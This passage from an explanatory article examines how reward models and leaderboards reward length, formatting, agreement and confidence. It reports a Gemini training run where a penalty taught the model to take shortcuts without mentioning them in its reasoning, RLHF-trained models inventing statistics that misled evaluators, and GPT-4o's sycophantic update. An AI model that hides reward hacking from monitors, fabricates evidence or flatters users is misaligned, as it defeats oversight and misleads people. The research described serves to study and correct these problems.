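where g is the fitted weight on length. On the test data, the weight on length is now exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the weights on all the other cues in the sum remain exactly as they were, which is what a correction for a single cue should achieve. It also means that every other way of raising the score without improving the answer still pays as well as before.

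If the invented question-and-answer site removes length from its formula, the score becomes 0.3 × citations + 0.2 × confident tone. The writer who padded an answer no longer gains from repeating the main point, but still gains 0.8 points from deleting every "perhaps".

The second difficulty is that g describes the test answers, and the trained model will write different ones. A reward model might raise its score for extra length in answers of 100 words and lower it in answers of 1,000. If the test data contain both kinds, g is an average that may be wrong for both. Training can then move the model towards answers for which the correction is too weak or too strong.

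A trained model's other habits also depend on which cues went together in the starting model's answers. Under the balance between reward and drift described above, this has a simple form if the reward is a weighted sum of cues and the cues follow bell curves. Removing the weight on length then changes the average confidence of the trained model by

change in confidence = −g × C / β,

where C is the covariance of length and confidence in the starting model's answers. C is negative if that model's shorter answers tend to be the more confident ones, and in that case the correction raises confidence. If its shorter answers merely contain less repetition, C is zero and confidence stays the same.

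Developers cannot tell from scores on the test data which of these will happen, because C is a property of the model they are about to train, and the test answers usually come from other models. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing four starting models while keeping the test data, the reward, the correction and the true quality of every test answer identical. Training with the corrected reward improves the first model without shifting another bias, and improves the second while another bias shifts. The third undergoes bias substitution, and the fourth gets worse without a shift in another bias. Any score computed from the test data is the same in all four cases, so it cannot distinguish a real fix from bias substitution, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of each test answer.

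The proof does not show that bias substitution is common, only that this kind of test cannot rule it out. For that, one has to look at what trained models write. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that comparing a model trained with the correction to one trained without it is enough to tell the outcomes apart:

| True quality | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
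| Stays the same | No real effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

This result assumes a measure of true quality, but researchers use reward models because they lack one. They can use a stand-in, such as accuracy on questions with known answers. They must also decide which biases to measure, and finding none of those does not rule out others. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. Either a short training run or best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the best of several answers, would be enough.

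### Length and sycophancy together

Sycophancy is another bias that a length penalty might increase. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Other Reddit users had judged every poster in the study to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for differences between models and between posts. Perhaps it takes more words to tell people tactfully that they were wrong than to agree with them.

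In the formula above, C is negative for length and sycophancy in these models, so removing a reward for length should make them more sycophantic. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on how often the model switched its answers sycophantically. That experiment used a different model and a different measure, so the prediction could still be right for advice about personal disputes. The link with length also depends on how sycophancy is measured. When the researchers asked the models separately for a simple verdict on each post, the verdicts had no reliable relation to the length of the answers.

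### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections with five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One, published by Huang and others in 2025, fits a curve relating reward to length, then subtracts the curve from the reward. On AlpacaEval questions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

That correlation pooled answers to different questions, but a reward model that selects an answer compares only answers to the same question. In those comparisons, the correction left the four strongest reward models favoring shorter answers on AlpacaEval, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that had taken. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it left all five favoring longer answers, and the four strongest did so more than before.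 AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate fell below its original level in two cases and improved in two, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points in one.

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers that propose or test ways of reducing such biases, including some of their own. None gave enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only in the retest. Another 12 found that quality improved in trained or selected answers but did not report the effect on a stated list of other biases. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the quality of such answers. No paper measured confidence in the answers of models trained or selected with the corrected reward, although a length penalty is particularly likely to affect it.

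Many of these corrections may work well. The survey found that most of the papers lacked evidence, and it found failures in only a few. Twelve papers measured improvements, which is some reason for optimism, although an improvement can hide a side effect.

### A penalty that taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts

Something similar can happen when developers penalize a visible sign of bad behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high reward without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for cheating.

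Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, states that language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who looked only at the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty had worked.

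The model still earned the same reward for a successful shortcut, so it could avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning. A length penalty similarly leaves other cues in place. The Google case has a further drawback because the penalized text was also the evidence developers would have used to detect the problem.

This run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty likely caused the silence about shortcuts in the first run. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

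## Formatting on model leaderboards

Developers also compete for places on public leaderboards, which compare finished language models. The best known is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Visitors' votes decide its rankings, so a model can climb by writing answers that look better. Since 2024 the operators have tried to subtract that effect from the rankings.

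### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two models, labeled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can then choose A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. This stops a model's reputation from affecting the vote. Arena also discards votes from conversations in which a visitor tried to make a model identify itself. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) puts these at less than 4% of the total.

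To turn votes into ratings, the site uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models do, but with a single strength, β, for each language model instead of a reward for each answer:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A program finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. It can compare two models even if they were never paired in a vote, and it gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The site publishes the strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a difference of 1 in β is about 174 points. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

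### Style control

In August 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, introduced a second version of the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how it adds a term for each of four features, namely an answer's length and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages:

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length it is based on

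(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so a gap of 20 tokens matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then rescales the results so that features can be compared. Each γ is the weight of that feature in visitors' votes. The program fits these weights together with the models' strengths. It can separate the two because the same models meet on many questions, and the difference in style varies from one question to the next.

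LMSYS fitted the weights in three ways:

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Length mattered far more than formatting. Lists seemed to matter quite a lot when the formula left out length, but most of that effect disappeared once length was included, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

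Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and its answers are one unit higher than B's on all four features. Without style control, A's lead in strength is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, or about 70 points. Style accounts for 0.249 + 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 = 0.323 of that lead, which leaves 0.082, or about 14 points. If the two models' answers had the same length and formatting, the formula predicts that A would win only 52% of the votes.

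### Which models moved

Small models lost the most when LMSYS introduced style control. On the overall leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. OpenAI's leading ChatGPT model stayed first.

GPT-4o-mini's high rank had puzzled people who used it. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style, with many lists and line breaks. Claude also refused too many requests. Style control could correct for the lists but not for the refusals.

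The site still uses this method. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes the code behind its leaderboards, which includes the extra terms for style-controlled rankings. In August 2025 LMArena announced in its changelog that the leaderboard for search tools would use the ordinary formula by default because style had different effects there, which implies that style control was already the default on some other leaderboards. In May 2026 Arena added two more terms for votes that it collects during ordinary chats. Visitors in these chats tended to favor the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

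### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released an open model, Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, reported a leaderboard score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". People could not download this version, which ranked second behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison first attributed the rank to the released model, then added a correction saying that he had missed the word "experimental".

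In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, promised to add the released version and said it would update its policies. In Meta's defense, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that the entry's name called it experimental.

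The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* suggests that Meta had tuned the experimental version to write detailed, well-structured answers with clear formatting. The answers also flattered people. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter wrote a mock recipe for winning on the site whose first step was to praise the user. Meta said it had "optimized for conversationality", according to AiNews.

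The released version of Maverick ranked 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models beat it, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Style control moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length, lists, headings and bold text probably explain only a small part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from praise and a friendlier tone, which the formula did not measure, or from answers that were more useful in conversation. The experimental version's appeal also outlasted its launch week. It still came ninth, 57 points behind the leader, when LMArena fitted the ordinary formula to votes it released in July 2025.

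In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended LMArena's style control to cover emojis and how positive an answer sounds, after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive.

### Private testing

The experimental Maverick was one of many versions that Meta tried on the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined contests from January to March 2025 and found 27 private models from Meta on the main leaderboard, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43 including the separate leaderboard for images. A company could test many versions under false names, see their scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

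To measure how much a company gains by testing several models and publishing only the best score, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so this difference was just luck, but publishing only the higher score would still put the model above those four. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

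With a margin of error of 20 points, luck alone would make the best of 27 identical copies score about 20 points too high on average. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional mechanism. Larger gains require versions that differ in how much voters like them. Singh and colleagues simulated that case, but their paper reports inconsistent gains: about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

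Companies with more models on the site also collect more of its data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising Chatbot Arena's share of the mixture from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from difficult questions asked on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Some of the gain may be real improvement at answering the kinds of questions visitors ask, but it would still make the leaderboard a worse guide to other uses.

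LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed parts of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the 100-point figure came from a plot unrelated to Chatbot Arena, and that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. The percentages differ largely because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's estimate for open-weight models brings the total to nearly 39%. According to The Decoder, LMArena also replied that the ranking includes only the final, public model, and that testing more versions does not automatically give a company an advantage.

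Under the policy it published in September 2025, LMArena still allowed companies to test several private versions of a model, but it marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people had voted on it after its release (LMArena, 2025). New votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but not the benefit of choosing the version whose style voters like best, because later voters will probably like it too.

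### Polished wrong answers

Some leaderboards use a model instead of visitors to judge answers. One is AlpacaEval, whose correction for length helped to inspire style control. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how such judges weigh factual errors against more visible flaws. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English, and corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Paid crowd workers, 20 experts and two models then compared the answers in pairs. The table shows the ratings, which all started at 1000, for five of the 12 kinds of answer.

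| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

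Both models preferred a fluent answer with major errors to a correct one in poor English. One such fluent answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Both models also rated a longer answer with several minor errors above a short correct one. The experts rated the ungrammatical answers well above those with major errors, but the crowd workers barely distinguished between them.

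The instructions asked the judges to consider the level of detail, so some preference for longer answers was reasonable. The experts also judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less precise. GPT-4 was far better than the crowd workers at separating correct answers from wrong ones when length and English were the same, but it gave too much weight to cues other than correctness.

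### Formatting and newer judges

More recent tests have isolated formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers, one in plain prose and the other in Markdown, the simple code that chatbots use for headings, lists and bold text. Both answers had the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for Markdown, so 0 means no overall preference and 1 means the judge always chose Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o only 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people are too few to establish what readers in general prefer.

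Formatting can also make a judge choose a worse answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a model add attractive formatting to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. The share of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong ranged from 12.2% for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 61.9% for Auto-J-13B, an older model trained specifically for judging. For the reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their length-penalty experiment, the share was 20.4%, compared with 15.5% in a similar test of length. Developers who train against that reward model may therefore have as much reason to worry about formatting as about length.

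These judges all date from 2025 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) tested five judges from 2026 for several other biases. The best-known one, a preference for an answer because of its position, had almost disappeared. But wordiness still biased all five, and emotional tone and appeals to authority also affected their verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that the stronger of its eight judges were less biased but not free of bias. One of them still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

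Asking a judge to score style separately may not solve the problem. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models grade answers to Arena-Hard questions for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the resulting rankings were almost identical, with correlations above 0.93. A judge that rated a model's answers highly on one criterion apparently rated them highly on nearly all the others, so its correctness score added little information to its other scores.

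Answers with no content have topped a leaderboard graded by a model judge. Training a model against such a judge gives it far more chances to find the judge's weaknesses than entering it on a leaderboard does.

### What style control cannot separate

Style control corrects only for the features in its formula. A developer who knows that it covers length, lists, headings and bold text can adjust tone, emojis or praise instead, much as a length penalty can shift training toward confident answers. Leaderboard operators can add terms for these features, but they first have to notice each new habit and have enough votes to estimate its weight.

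Like a length penalty, style control can remove real differences in quality. LMSYS acknowledged this, noting that step-by-step explanations may make answers both longer and better. If voters choose such answers for their reasoning, the formula may give some of the credit to length. In the worked example, style control cut model A's lead from 70 points to 14. But if A's answers were longer because B kept leaving out half the solution, the 70-point lead was more accurate.

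Formatting can also be part of quality. Numbered steps help a reader keep their place while installing software, and headings help a reader find the relevant part of a long answer. Headings would be out of place in a letter of condolence. A single weight for headings averages over these cases, so it may penalize a model that uses them well and penalize too little one that uses them everywhere.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials, which could show voters the same answer with and without formatting. These trials would separate the effect of formatting on votes from the effects of other differences between models. Researchers would also have to test whether formatting helped readers use the answer, for instance to install software correctly.

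## Agreement and confident tone

Arena's style control covers length and formatting, but an answer can also win votes by agreeing with the reader or sounding confident. People tend to like having their opinions confirmed, and an answer without hedges sounds as if its writer knows the subject. Both cues often go with quality, since a good answer agrees with a user who is right and experts have less need to hedge. They are also harder to discount than length. Anyone can see that an answer is long, but a reader who believes a false claim has little reason to distrust an answer that repeats it.

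### What people's choices reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), from Anthropic, is the best-known early study of sycophancy. It tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

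Those assistants are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for a cause in the data used to train such models. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic collection of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison φ was 1, 0 or −1. They then fitted a weight α to each feature:

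probability that A is preferred = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)).

This formula correctly predicted people's choices on 71.3% of the pairs left out of the fitting, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

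No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, but even a shift that small can have a large effect. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward lead of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points. With the drift penalty of 0.1 from the earlier calculation about length, that lead would make an answer about 11 times as likely as an otherwise equal one.

In a second experiment, a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. To get convincing sycophantic answers, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model for Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored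 higher 45% of the time.

The 95% figure probably overstates the preference for agreement, because a bare correction is also short and uninformative, so the comparison with explained corrections is fairer. Crowd workers who made the same comparison usually chose the explained correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they could not look anything up. Their errors therefore came less from hearing their own views confirmed than from being unable to tell a good argument from a bad one.

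### Preferences or earlier training?

Training against the Claude 2 reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using it to pick the best of several answers reduced others. Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the model being trained was already sycophantic beforehand. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up with three families of small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A base model learns from general text, then from example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and then goes through preference training. The table gives the three families' average sycophancy score on three benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

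| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged (SycEval) | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validates the user in personal matters (ELEPHANT) | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase in the second and third rows came from the example answers. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase was in the OLMo 3 family, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after a further stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

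This weakens but doesn't refute the usual explanation that human raters taught models to flatter. The models had between three and eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Human preferences could also have entered a model indirectly, through example answers written by other models. OpenAI has said that it uses ideal answers written by people or by existing models. If those existing models had learned from human preferences, their answers could have passed the preferences on.

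People do not reward agreement indiscriminately either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. So agreement partly tracked quality in these data, as length did for the invented question-and-answer site. A reward model that learns only the average pattern will still reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

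### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is longer and more tentative about the cause.

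OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

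Before the release, OpenAI's standard test results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. Its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag the problem either, which OpenAI says was because some of its expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some testers still felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because of the favorable figures, a decision it later called wrong.

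The A/B test was badly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI uses such tests to look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and it had trained the updated model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well in the test.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

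OpenAI established that the new version was more sycophantic, that the update had added the feedback signal and that its tests had missed the change. But it called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account describes retraining the model without the new signal, which would have been the obvious way to test the explanation.

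The explanation is plausible, because a small change in weights can reverse what training rewards. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and three points higher on user ratings. If the ratings make up 10% of the total weight, flattery changes the reward by −0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6. At 30%, it changes the reward by −0.7 + 0.9 = +0.2. Training favors flattery once the ratings' weight exceeds 25%. If that weight starts at 15%, two adjustments that each add 7 percentage points would look harmless when tested separately, since each brings it only to 22%, but together they would bring it to 29%.

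OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavior problems block a release even if the metrics look good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction still depends on what users like, only over a longer period.

### How sycophantic are newer models?

How sycophantic a model appears depends heavily on the test. In Yang and colleagues' results, the final models sided with users' opinions in more than nine cases out of ten but gave up correct answers under pressure in only about half. Giving up a correct answer is clearly a mistake, but siding with the user may not be when the opinion concerns politics or philosophy, as some of these did. Tests of commercial assistants also disagree. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Google's Gemini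 was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly tests factual claims, and the least on ELEPHANT, which covers personal advice. A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy on one benchmark without making the model less sycophantic in general.

*SWAY* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have found models to be considerably more sycophantic when people make statements than when they ask questions, and more so when people speak in the first person. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to be warm and empathetic are more sycophantic, so developers who reward warmth may get agreement along with it.

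Several experiments have measured the effect on users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes work by Myra Cheng and others on conflicts between people, in which sycophantic AI made users more confident in their position and less willing to repair the relationship. It also describes a technical task where sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions. *SWAY* cites 2026 research by Batista and Griffiths as evidence that sycophantic answers make people more confident in what they already believe without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

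According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Cheng's team also found that people can prefer and trust sycophantic advice. This is the most awkward finding for a developer, because the people the advice harms may still rate it highly.

### Expressed uncertainty

Raters can reward confidence for much the same reason they reward agreement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists RLHF among the causes of overconfidence, on the grounds that it rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. This is consistent with the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which a length penalty made a model more confident as it became less accurate.

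Marking down a hedge is often reasonable. "Paris is probably the capital of France" is a worse answer than "Paris is the capital of France." But an evaluator who doesn't know the answer can't tell a needless "probably" from one that reflects real doubt. A model that drops both kinds will score higher, and its readers will lose a useful warning.

Written grading rules can have the same effect as raters' tastes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. The grading rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false statements.

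### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers to test whether training a model on human feedback makes people worse at spotting errors. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

The researchers trained models with about seven billion parameters against three rewards. Two were reward models for the reading task, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They had observed that people checking programs usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

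People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after |
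|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely rose. The last two columns show the evaluators' false-positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain the increase in that rate. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model on the reading task, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers.

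Before training, the model often argued for one answer and then chose the other, which made its errors easier to notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model's programs were harder to read and passed the three to five tests that evaluators typically wrote, even when they failed most of a fuller set. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

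Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than training in general.

Time pressure probably made the effect larger. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so an evaluator with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. But people who rate answers for a living or vote on a leaderboard may spend even less time. The models were also small and the tasks narrow, so the size of the increase may not carry over to current models.

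Tone is only part of this result. The evaluators were right to look for consistency and evidence, which usually make an argument better, but training increased these cues without increasing the correctness that normally accompanies them.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

An evaluator that gives no credit for "I don't know" can encourage false confidence even if it doesn't favor a confident tone. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that this is a major reason why language models still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

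They argue that a model's initial training on text leaves it unable to work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but they argue that this does not fully happen because of the benchmarks developers compete on. These give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so a guess can only help the model's score.

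Suppose a model has a probability p of being right, and a wrong answer costs L points. The average score of a guess is

p − L × (1 − p),

while "I don't know" scores 0. With no penalty, a guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6 on average. With a penalty of 3 it earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model does better to decline.

| Penalty for an error | Guess at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% | Guessing pays above |
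|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold for each benchmark first, stating it in the question, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. Some school examinations have long used such penalties. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gave any credit for declining to answer.

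Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* in 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

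### Objections to the argument

The argument shows that guessing improves scores under this kind of grading, but not how much of the problem the grading causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, but ran no experiment to separate their effects. The incentive is also indirect, because benchmark scores need not be used in training. The scores affect models mainly through developers' choices of data, methods and versions to release.

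Falsehoods have rival explanations too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists human raters' preference for agreement as a separate source, and describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. A model can still avoid false statements by declining to answer when it is unsure, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions. A model might learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing otherwise. Scoring answers as right, wrong or missing also leaves out partial expressions of doubt, such as "I would guess 1912", and gives a wrong birthday the same score as a wrong dose of medicine.

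### Tests of penalties for errors

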